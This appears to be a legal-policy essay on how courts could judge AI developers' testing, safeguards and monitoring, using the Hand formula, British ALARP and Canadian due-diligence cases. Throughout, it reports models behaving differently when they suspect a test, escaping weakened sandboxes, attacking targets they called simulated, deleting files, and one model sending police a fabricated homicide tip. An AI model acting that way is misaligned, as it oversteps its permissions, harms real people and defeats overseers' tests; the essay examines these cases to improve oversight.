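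The 96% figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour, since it might have considered the possibility of a test and carried on as usual. Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring that change by using tools that inspect a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

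A model that suspects it is being tested might follow the rules more carefully, or it might take more risks because it believes nobody real can get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model calls the setting a simulation in its reasoning.

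Courts should adopt the same rule. A developer that saw its agent wipe a simulated archive shouldn't be able to dismiss the result on the grounds that the agent had taken it for a test, since the agent may make the same judgement about a real archive. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspected a test. If a model completed 3,000 clean runs but considered in 96% of them that it might be in a test, only 120 runs would remain in which it showed no suspicion. In the worst case, where suspicion suppressed all misbehaviour, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate would come from those 120 runs alone and would be 2.5% instead of 0.1%. The developer could improve on that bound by showing that suspicion makes little difference.

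Before release, a developer can check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by making the same test look more and less realistic and comparing the results. Anthropic ran similar experiments in the September review, restarting its models from points partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour as the signs of a real target grew clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A low failure rate is much more convincing if it stays about the same however realistic the test looks. If the developer never checked, its expert should have to explain why the court should assume that suspicion didn't matter.

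### What a measured rate can prove in court

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

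Such figures are strong evidence of what the developer knew. Anthropic could hardly claim surprise if one of these models later used a password it had found outside its permitted area. Under a negligence rule, that would largely settle foreseeability and leave the question of whether the company did enough. The figures would help Anthropic on that question if it could show that it saw the 39%, treated it as a problem and reduced it.

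They also suggest what was achievable. The gap between 39% and about 3% is surely too large to be luck, so someone harmed by Mythos 5 might argue that a safer model was possible. But a later success doesn't prove that the developer could have managed it earlier. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using later safety improvements to prove negligence, although a court may admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it.

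Even with 1,000 scenarios for each model, chance alone could easily produce the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%. A lawyer who cited only these numbers as proof that Mythos 5.2 was safer than Opus 5.5 would be misleading the jury.

The figures also don't measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because Anthropic chose the scenarios and weakened the sandbox to make misbehaviour possible. Pogorelec adds that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic thinks this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Some of the improvement since Mythos 5 could therefore come from better recognition of tests, though there is no evidence that it does.

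Rates for one model can vary widely between tests. Mythos 5 scored 39% in the weakened sandbox. In Anthropic's later imitation of a break-in, it committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of an AISI exercise. Each rate describes the model in only one setting, so a court should ask how closely that setting resembles the one in which the harm occurred.

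The escape rate also depends on which runs are counted. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI's testers told Mythos 5.2 to try to escape from their most weakly protected simulated sandbox, it succeeded without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped without setting off an alarm about 16% of the time. A claimant's lawyer could truthfully quote the 45% and a defendant's lawyer the 16%. The 45% is more useful for judging what the model can do, while the refusals are relevant to what it would do if asked.

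A general failure rate cannot establish what caused a particular loss. If an agent deletes useful files in 3% of tests, a patient whose allergy records disappeared still has to show that the agent, not a receptionist, deleted them. The logs will usually be better evidence of that than any evaluation.

Whatever the rate, the court should also look at how the developer responded to it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that judges use an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Under that approach, the court would compare the test records with the finished system. If the tests had shown the agent deleting useful files, and the released version could still delete an archive without asking anyone, thorough testing would make the supplier look worse.

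### Who should do the testing

A developer's own staff know its models best and can test them earliest, but they have an interest in a good result. Some companies try to address this by keeping the reviewers separate from the people who build the model. When Anthropic published its risk report on Mythos Preview with some passages blacked out, it gave the full text to an internal Stress-Testing Team. That is better than having no second reader, but the team's members work for the company whose conclusions they are checking.

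Outside evaluators are more independent but usually see less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff received company equipment, office space and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

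OpenAI divided the work among more organisations, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each with an agreed scope. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

For a court, the main difference is scope. Evaluators who can look almost anywhere may find a hazard that the developer never listed, of the sort that Anthropic's own tests missed before the break-ins. Evaluators with agreed scopes can examine their own subjects closely, and four organisations are less likely than one to overlook the same problem. But all four may miss a problem that none of them was assigned to examine. A judge should therefore ask who set the scope and whether it included the hazard that caused the harm. METR is also part of both companies'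 arrangements, so its opinions of the two are less separate than they might look.

A developer's right to redact can keep readers from seeing much of the evidence behind an evaluation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If METR hadn't had that right, readers might have thought the published evidence was all it had.

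Unlike those readers, a court can often order a company to produce the full version confidentially. A clinic that relies on the public report to choose a supplier has no such power. So an outside assessment may be good evidence that the developer took care, but give its customers much less reassurance than the words "independently assessed" suggest.

Who controls the wording also matters. METR did a separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement, and wrote the first draft of the summary. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Any edits may not have changed anything important, but if such a summary became evidence in a trial, the other side's lawyer would want to see the first draft.

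Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it thinks evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests matter too. Repeatability is especially important in litigation, where an expert for the other side may want to run the test again. The point is a good one, although Solaiman has an interest in the matter because Anthropic is discussing a possible evaluation role with Hugging Face.

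Embedded evaluators could also give courts a rare kind of record, one made by knowledgeable outsiders before anyone knew what would go wrong. Their notes would be much less biased by hindsight than the opinion of an expert hired after the accident. But the notes would only help with the subjects the evaluators examined. METR's October assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it would be almost no use in a dispute about deleted medical records.

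### When the test itself is dangerous

Testing a model's full capabilities means removing safeguards and supplying realistic tools, which can make the test more dangerous than ordinary use. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. An alert revealed the attempt, which did no damage. Other tests in 2026 were less well contained and reached real targets.

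A developer therefore has to take reasonable care in testing as well as in the product. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how one tester responded to such an incident. The tester paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered the design of the tests. It resumed most of its evaluations only after making these changes. Other testers now have a published example to follow, so a similar lapse will be harder to excuse.

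A developer that hires someone else to run a test must still exercise due diligence. One outside partner built all the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents, and Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. The reasoning about contractors in *Sault Ste. Marie* supports this. If a developer can decide who receives a model without safeguards, and on what conditions, it can be expected to use that control.

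None of this justifies skipping dangerous tests, because an untested model may do the same things later, when customers are using it. But a tester that can't confirm that its environment is isolated should postpone the test until it can.

### What weak, adequate and strong testing look like

The table below is the author's synthesis, not a legal standard. Adequate testing should normally be enough where the possible harm is limited and correctable. Where the harm would be irreversible or very widespread, a judge could reasonably expect something close to the last column. A judge should also allow for the developer's position. A small firm that builds on another company's model can rely on that company's tests for some rows, but the small firm is usually the only one that can test its own tools and permissions.

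| | Weak | Adequate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | A generic list, or none | A dated list that covers likely uses and published incidents | Also impossible tasks and mixed signals, with the results that would stop release fixed in advance |
| What the model can do | One attempt, with safeguards on | Many attempts, with safeguards off and good tools | Also attempts by outside specialists |
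| What it tends to do | Asking the model how it would behave | Realistic simulated work in which nobody asks it to misbehave | Also evidence from supervised real use, with separate results for each hazard |
| Tools and permissions | Tests of the bare model only | The tools and permissions that customers usually give it | Also messy or badly configured settings, and warnings about untested ones |
| Clean results | "We found no failures" | The number of runs and the 3/*n* bound | Also the number of different situations, the share of failures the testers would notice, and the failures expected at full use |
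| Evaluation awareness | Nobody measured it | The developer measured how often the model suspected a test | The developer also measured how suspicion changed its behaviour |
| Changes | One round of tests, never repeated | Relevant tests repeated after each major change | Fresh tests on the final version, with earlier rounds disclosed |
| Internal use | No tests until release | Tests before the model reaches live systems | Access that widens in stages as results come in |
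| Who tested | Only the team that built the model | A separate internal team with full access | Also outsiders with broad access who can publish, and can disclose any redactions |
| Safety of the tests | Isolation assumed | Isolation checked before each dangerous test | Also live monitoring and someone ready to stop the run |

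## Judging the safeguards

Tests prevent harm only if someone acts on the results. If the clinic's supplier learns from its tests that the agent sometimes deletes files people still need, it has to decide what to do, and a court may later have to decide whether it did enough. American, British and Canadian courts all weigh the danger against the trouble of preventing it, but in different ways.

### The Hand formula

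In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in Manhattan, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Men from a tug had carelessly adjusted its mooring lines. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, and its attendant had been away for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

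Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. He put no numbers into the formula. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and crews were constantly moving barges, so an accident was fairly likely, and it was reasonable to expect the owner to keep an attendant aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

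Most safeguards reduce a risk without removing it, so it is useful to compare a safeguard's cost with the expected loss it averts. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. It averts 1.5% of $500 million, or $7.5 million a year on average, so the developer should have it.

But the 2% may be little more than a guess. If the true figure were 0.4%, and the safeguard still removed three-quarters of the risk, it would avert only $1.5 million a year in expected harm, and the developer could leave it out. The safeguard is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of disaster without it is above about 0.53%. Experience won't settle which figure is right. A system with a 2% yearly chance of disaster has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 96% for a system with a 0.4% yearly chance. Ten years without a disaster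 would therefore hardly help the developer choose between the two figures, and few AI models stay in use that long.

This uncertainty helps the developer less than one might expect. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance at 2%, another puts it at 0.02%, and the court finds them equally believable. The average is about 1%, at which the safeguard averts roughly $3.8 million a year and due diligence still requires it. Because the average depends almost entirely on the higher estimate, a court needs a good reason to take that estimate seriously. Otherwise, a claimant could win by finding an expert who gives a high enough one.

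The burden is also hard to measure, because it includes useful work that the safeguard prevents. The formula is therefore most helpful when the safeguard is very cheap. If a $20,000 safeguard worked as well as the $2 million one, it would be worth having even if the loss had only a 1 in 18,000 chance of happening each year. A court should look for missing cheap safeguards before it hears experts argue about expensive ones.

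### Gross disproportion

British safety law requires more. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of a 1949 Court of Appeal decision, explains that mine owners had to make the roof and sides of underground roads secure. An owner who failed to do so could avoid civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable". The court held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and was excused only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

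The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces workplace safety law in Britain. Its guidance for inspectors, *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable"), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. Between these extremes, a precaution can be compulsory even if it costs more than the harm it averts.

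How much more is unclear. HSE notes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance, and HSE has no formula of its own. Its nuclear inspectors start from the rule of thumb that costs may reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The table applies two of these limits to the $2 million safeguard, assuming that the safeguard always removes three-quarters of the risk and that the $500 million loss consists mainly of deaths and injuries.

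| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Average loss averted a year | Hand formula | British test, limit of 3 | British test, limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7.5 million | Due | Due | Due |
| 0.4% | $1.5 million | Not due | Due | Due |
| 0.1% | $375,000 | Not due | Not due | Due |
| 0.02% | $75,000 | Not due | Not due | Not due |

The burden of proof may matter even more than the multiplier. In an American negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the precaution was worth taking, while under the rule in *Edwards* the defendant has to show that it wasn't. If nobody can say whether the chance of harm was 2% or 0.02%, the burden of proof alone could decide the case.

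HSE also expects a company to vary its assumptions and show how the result changes, particularly if it uses the figures to argue that a further precaution was not worthwhile. It would be sensible to ask the same of an AI developer under any of these rules. A developer has done little analysis if it rejected a safeguard because of a single estimate of the risk, without checking how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision.

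### The Canadian factors

Canadian judges usually assess due diligence without calculating anything. In *R. v. Gonder* (1981), a Yukon court said that the care required depends mainly on five things: the gravity of the potential harm, its likelihood, the available alternatives, the skill required, and how far the accused could control the causes of the offence.

The Territorial Court of Yukon's *R. v. Pauch* (2023) quotes this list in a case about beef jerky. A butcher's shop in Whitehorse had made a trial batch containing cannabis, and 33 people, including two infants, became ill after eating jerky from the shop. Two of the shop's workers testified that the jerky had no quality control. The judge compared the owner with a reasonable person in the food business, rather than an ordinary citizen, and held that selling food to so many people required a high standard of care.

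Keen and colleagues explain that courts often judge alternatives by comparing what the accused did with what it could have done, and that they expect anyone who chooses a dangerous activity to take the measures it needs. In the clinic's case, the potential harm was grave because the supplier's agent could reach the only copy of the records. A 30-day delay before permanent deletion was an easy alternative. The supplier was expected to have specialist skill, and it controlled what the agent could do by default. The likelihood of harm may be unknown, but the other four factors all support a strict standard.

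A judge can usefully reach that conclusion without claiming to know a probability. But a list of factors without weights leaves more room for hindsight, and the list can grow. In 1992 an Ontario court compiled 14 factors, including economic considerations, the complexities involved and how promptly the accused responded.

Judges tend to be persuaded by evidence that a company cut back its own safeguards. Syncrude, which was convicted over the birds in its waste pond, had deployed its bird-scaring equipment late and had cut back the equipment and its staff. The judge said oil companies would be well advised to follow an expert's recommendations on timing and training, but did not make them a condition of reasonable care. An AI developer that removes a safeguard to save money can expect similar criticism, even if it would not have been at fault for lacking an ideal one.

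### When every company has the same weakness

Developers will point out that their competitors took the same precautions. The standard reply is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the American coast each lost a barge in a gale. A government station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had received one and taken shelter. The radios on these two tugs belonged to the captains and didn't work.

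Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but he thought "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A good radio was cheap and reliable, and gave a crew warnings they could not get any other way. He also gave great weight to the four captains who had sheltered, because they were impartial experts who had faced the same decision at the same time. A court judging an AI developer should look for similar evidence. If a competitor saw a similar test result and delayed its release or restricted its agent, its decision is better evidence than an expert's opinion after the accident.

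Some tugs had radios, so *The T.J. Hooper* didn't involve a precaution that everyone had neglected, but a later case did. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a page of decisions that cite the tug case, includes *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which eye doctors had followed their profession's practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma. The Supreme Court of Washington still held them negligent. The decision was bold because courts usually let doctors' own practices set the standard, a tradition that doesn't protect AI developers.

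When every AI company has the same weakness, whether they were negligent depends mainly on whether a remedy was available. Banks have long required a second person to approve large payments, and office software has long kept deleted files recoverable for a while. If no AI company did anything similar for its agents, all of them might be negligent. The fact that they all omitted the precaution would be weak evidence that it wasn't worthwhile, because a handful of competing companies all have the same reason not to be the first to accept an expense or a delay.

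A developer isn't negligent for failing to fix a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. For example, no developer has a reliable way to stop models from recognising tests. But a developer can still be negligent if it acts as though the problem didn't exist. If it can't trust its tests, it should rely more on restricting what the model can do, or keep the model away from tasks where failure would be disastrous.

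Adoption by a few companies proves that a precaution is possible, but a court still has to ask whether it was worth the cost. HSE tells inspectors that a high standard doesn't become compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. This is compatible with Hand's view that the tug owners who thought a radio necessary were right and the others were too slack, because Hand was writing about a cheap device.

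In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported American cases and found that meeting a formal standard is almost never conclusive, and that failing to meet one is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. Courts ask whether the standard applied to this defendant and this risk, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. A certificate will therefore help a developer but won't settle the case. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to be especially cautious with AI standards, because organisations are writing them before much experience of accidents has accumulated.

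### The main kinds of safeguard

A developer can't design a safeguard specifically for behaviour it hasn't imagined. Some safeguards can still work against such behaviour because they limit the actions available to a system, however it behaves.

Limits on access and permissions are the best example. The clinic's agent could be allowed to move files but not erase them, or to work on office documents but not patient records. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes agents hiring people through online labour platforms to carry out physical tasks, which requires a user to have given the agent card details or a login. An agent with no way to pay can't hire helpers, even if its developer never considered that it might try. So a court should ask whether the agent had more access than its job required, and who decided that.

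Isolation goes further by separating a system from the internet or other computers. It suits dangerous tests and early trials. But most customers would find a completely isolated agent useless, so the burden of isolation rises sharply once a product goes on sale.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. It protects every customer at once and leaves most of the model's usefulness intact. But refusal is a learned behaviour and therefore unreliable, and it is poorly suited to preventing accidents that begin with an innocent request. The clinic asked only for more disk space, so refusal training alone would have given little protection against what followed.

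Human approval means that an agent needs a person's consent before taking certain actions. The value of this safeguard depends on whether that person has the time and information to make a real decision. A receptionist who gets 200 unexplained requests a day will soon approve them all. One request a week would be far more useful if it explained, for example, that the agent was about to erase the only copy of 4,000 patient records. Mukherjee and Chang observe that commercial agent tools now let customers choose how much approval to require, including none. If a supplier makes approval the default and clearly warns customers about turning it off, it has a good argument that a clinic that does so should share the blame.

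The last option is not to run the system, or not to use it for a particular job. The burden is then the benefit people lose, which is very large for some uses and trivial for others. The clinic would have lost little, because it could have solved its problem by buying another disk. A developer can also withhold an agent from a few dangerous settings and sell it everywhere else, so it seldom has to choose between accepting the risk and not releasing the agent at all.

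### Using several safeguards together

No safeguard is perfect, so careful developers use several. Suppose two safeguards each fail to stop 5% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, 5% of 5% of dangerous actions would get past both, which is 0.25%, or 25 in 10,000.

Now suppose that in 1% of cases something defeats both safeguards at once. Each still fails 5% of the time overall, so each must fail in about 4% of the remaining cases. The chance that both fail is 1% plus about 0.16% (99% of 4% of 4%), or 1.16%. Roughly 116 of the 10,000 actions get through, more than four times as many as before.

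Adding another safeguard with the same weakness does little to help. If a third safeguard had the same 5% failure rate and shared the 1% weakness, the joint failure rate would fall only from 1.16% to about 1.01%, compared with 0.0125% if all three were independent. Halving the shared weakness would help much more, cutting the rate for two safeguards to about 0.7%.

Safeguards that rest on the same judgement are likely to share a weakness, as when copies of one model check each other's work. If the clinic's agent doesn't recognise that an oddly named folder holds allergy records, a second copy checking its deletions will probably miss it too. A backup would be a better second layer, because it doesn't depend on knowing which files matter. A developer that advertises several layers of protection should therefore have tested them together, because multiplying their separate failure rates can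 make a system look much safer than it is.

HSE reminds inspectors that the law doesn't require every possible barrier, and that accidents sometimes happen even after a company has done everything reasonably practicable. But Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and advises companies to document their controls. The most useful document would record which further safeguards the developer considered and why it rejected them.

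### The developer's own safety framework

Many leading developers publish safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists typical contents, including conditions for halting a model's deployment or development. A framework is an attractive standard for judging a developer because the developer chose it, and so can hardly object that a judge invented it afterwards.

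A safety framework can also be a poor measure of due diligence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks concentrate on some risks and neglect others, and they typically lack the numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power. A framework written about biological weapons and cyberattacks might contain nothing relevant to a clinic's missing records, so full compliance would not show whether the supplier took care.

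A framework's wording can leave gaps even for the dangers it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines Amazon's promise not to deploy models above certain thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Amazon didn't promise to pause development, and it is unclear whether "deploy" includes use by its own staff. Someone harmed by a model in internal use might be unable to show that Amazon had broken its framework, but could still argue that any reasonable developer would have stopped.

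Breaking a safety framework is stronger evidence about a developer's diligence than complying with one. If a developer promised to isolate a certain kind of model and then didn't, the promise shows that the developer recognised the danger and thought the precaution feasible. Corporate Compliance Insights warns that claimants may present a company's public commitments as a self-imposed duty that it failed to meet. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, notes that courts generally treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

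Still, breaking a promise shouldn't automatically count as negligence. The breach might have had nothing to do with the harm, as might be true of a report published two weeks late, or the promise might have required more than reasonable care. If courts punished every broken promise, developers would promise less. Ramakrishnan already expects the fear of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks, which is partly why he wants regulators or independent experts to check their work in advance.

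Developers can also change their frameworks, and the timing of a change may be suspicious. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a pattern of companies breaking or altering commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project is a campaigning watchdog, but its complaint that companies both write the standards and judge their own compliance is fair. HSE, however, allows an employer to relax a standard it set for itself, as long as what remains is good enough. A developer should have the same freedom if it learns that a danger is smaller than it feared or finds an equally effective safeguard that costs less. A court should ask for the reasons the developer recorded when it made the change. If those reasons are mostly about the release date and hardly about the risk, the court should hold the developer to its original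 promise unless the developer can show that the weaker safeguard was adequate.

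## Judging the monitoring and the response to warning signs

Monitoring can catch some failures that did not occur during testing and that safeguards do not cover. For example, a developer that never predicted an agent would mistake an allergy archive for unneeded files can still notice that 4,000 patient records have just disappeared. So the less a developer could have known beforehand, the more its diligence depends on how soon it noticed the problem and what it did next.

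Suppose an update makes the supplier's agent start wiping one clinic's archives each day. If the supplier notices on the second day and switches off deletion, two clinics lose their records. If it takes ten weeks, 70 clinics do. The first loss may have been unforeseeable, but the later ones became foreseeable as soon as the supplier knew about the first, or should have known. A developer can therefore have a good excuse for the first accidents in a series but not for the later ones.

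Monitoring is a poor substitute for a safeguard when the harm is immediate and permanent. But an alert about erased allergy records can still protect a patient who is allergic to penicillin if the clinic receives it before anyone prescribes the drug.

### From the log to the remedy

Somebody has to record what the system does, set up alerts, read them, stop the system if necessary, tell the people affected and fix the cause. A failure at any step can make the rest useless, and each step leaves its own evidence in the developer's files.

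| Task | What it would mean for the clinic | How failure shows in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A log of the request, the files the agent erased and any approval | Missing periods, or the agent's summary without its actual commands |
| Raising an alert | A warning when an agent erases a whole archive | The deletion is in the log, but no alert followed, or someone had turned the alert off |
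| Reading it | A qualified person looks within hours | Long queues, or hundreds of alerts closed within seconds |
| Stopping the system | The person on duty can suspend the agent's power to delete | Messages asking for permission while the agent keeps running |
| Telling those affected | The clinic learns the same day which records are gone | A long gap between confirming the loss and first contacting the clinic |
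| Changing something | A repair, a new test and a search for similar cases | The same failure again, after someone marked the first one "resolved" |

The log should come from the software that carries out the agent's commands, because the agent's own account may be wrong. The best alerts for unforeseen behaviour respond to results, such as a mass deletion, a payment or a message to an outsider. A developer can set up these alerts without guessing why an agent might take those actions. Sometimes an accident reveals the behaviour instead, as with the crash that exposed OpenAI's models.

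If an employee needs a manager's consent to suspend an agent at three in the morning, the agent will probably keep running for hours. A sensible rule lets the person on duty stop it alone and requires a senior person's approval to restart it. The board should also make sure nobody is penalized for stopping the system over a false alarm.

The repair should deal with the setting as well as the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes the company's July break-ins partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Retraining the model alone would have left the faulty internet connection in place. The company reported changes to its containment and monitoring, new practices for outside evaluators, and early research into how such willingness to do harm arises.

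Even leading developers have weaknesses here, and in October 2026 METR reported gaps in one company's monitoring of its own agents.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose customers run an agent a million times a day and 10 of those runs are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real. Harmless runs are so much more common that even a tiny share of them far outnumbers the harmful ones.

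Accuracy is therefore a nearly meaningless measure of a monitor, because one that never raised an alert would be right about 99.999% of these runs. A court should ask what share of harmful runs the monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises.

Someone then has to read 1,009 alerts a day. At five minutes each, that takes 84 hours, or 14 people reading for six hours a day. Covering weekends brings the team to about 20. If each person costs $100,000 a year, the developer pays $2 million a year to find roughly 3,300 harmful runs, or about $600 per run. Under the Hand formula, the team is worth having if catching a harmful run early prevents more than $600 of harm on average. That is almost certainly true for an agent that can erase medical records, but may not be for one that writes birthday messages.

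A developer with two reviewers has in effect decided to leave most of its alerts unread. That isn't always careless, but the developer should then choose which alerts to read, starting with those where the harm would be serious and could still be prevented. Closing alerts at random, or reading only the most recent, would be hard to defend.

A second automated check can reduce the number of alerts people have to review. If it removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 8 of the 9 real alerts, reviewers get 58 alerts a day, of which about 1 in 7 is real. Three or four people could then spend 20 minutes on each. But the developer now misses 2 harmful runs a day instead of 1, and will miss more if the second check tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

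In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and other internal activity in two stages, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged record would have needed more than 75 working years, so using AI for the second stage was reasonable. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious.

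Searching old records can take time, but an alert about an agent that is still acting may be useless by the next day. The monitor should hold any irreversible action until someone has reviewed it. Based on the figures above, this would delay only about 1 run in 1,000, a small burden if the reviewers respond quickly.

A developer that counts alerts without recording how they turned out could also miss a tenfold increase in harmful runs. If an update raised harmful runs from 10 a day to 100, confirmed cases would rise from 9 to 90, but total alerts would rise only from about 1,009 to 1,090, an increase that a busy day could also produce.

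The developer also needs evidence for the 90% detection rate. It can get this by planting simulated harmful runs and counting how many the monitor flags, as long as the simulated runs resemble real ones. Reading unflagged runs at random won't provide this evidence, because only about one in a million is harmful.

Given these numbers, a court should be cautious about drawing conclusions from a single failure. The monitor in the example misses a harmful run every day, so one missed run or unread alert does not prove that the monitoring was bad. It is fairer to ask whether the developer chose the alert rules and staffing sensibly, and whether the unread alert should have been near the top of the queue.

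### Incidents that Anthropic found months later

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later.

The model had been taking part in an automated test that required it to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The tip ended up as spam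 and the police did not investigate it, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that an Anthropic model under test had also submitted one non-immigrant visa application through the State Department's public website in May and 19 more in August. The company told the department on 8 October. Officials had processed none of the applications, and nobody had hacked the department's systems.

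Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds cases in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or accessed data that the owner had restricted or charged for. Anthropic said that the cases it had identified had minimal effects and that the behaviour was much less severe than the break-ins. This assessment seems right about the effects, but it is less reassuring about the monitoring, because a model that can file a false police tip unnoticed might also do something worse unnoticed.

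Anthropic deserves some credit for the late discovery, because it had kept the records, searched them, and told the agencies and the public what it found. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have found the May visa application. If courts treated late discovery as worse than no discovery, they would give developers a reason not to search.

But had Anthropic noticed the application in May, it might have prevented the police tip and the 19 applications that followed. By 30 July, it had published three cases of models breaking into real systems during tests. A claimant could argue that it should then have checked its other tests with internet access before the August forms went out. An alert for any form sent to a government website during a test would have been fairly simple to set up, though that is easier to say in hindsight. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet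 access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

A search can also miss things. Anthropic's first review, of roughly 141,000 records, relied on an AI agent to search them and overlooked a set in which the models had internet access. The company noticed the gap in August while collecting records to share with METR, and found a break-in from January. This is a practical argument for giving outsiders access to records, because preparing to share them can expose what an internal search missed.

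A court should separate the time a developer takes to discover an incident from the time it then takes to tell anyone. The time to discovery is evidence of the quality of the monitoring, and the court should compare it with the time a reasonable monitoring system would have taken. Once the developer knows, it has much less excuse for delay. It needs time to confirm the event and find the right person to call, but days are usually enough. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another 11 to disclose it publicly. The 72 days need more explanation because further incidents could have happened in that time.

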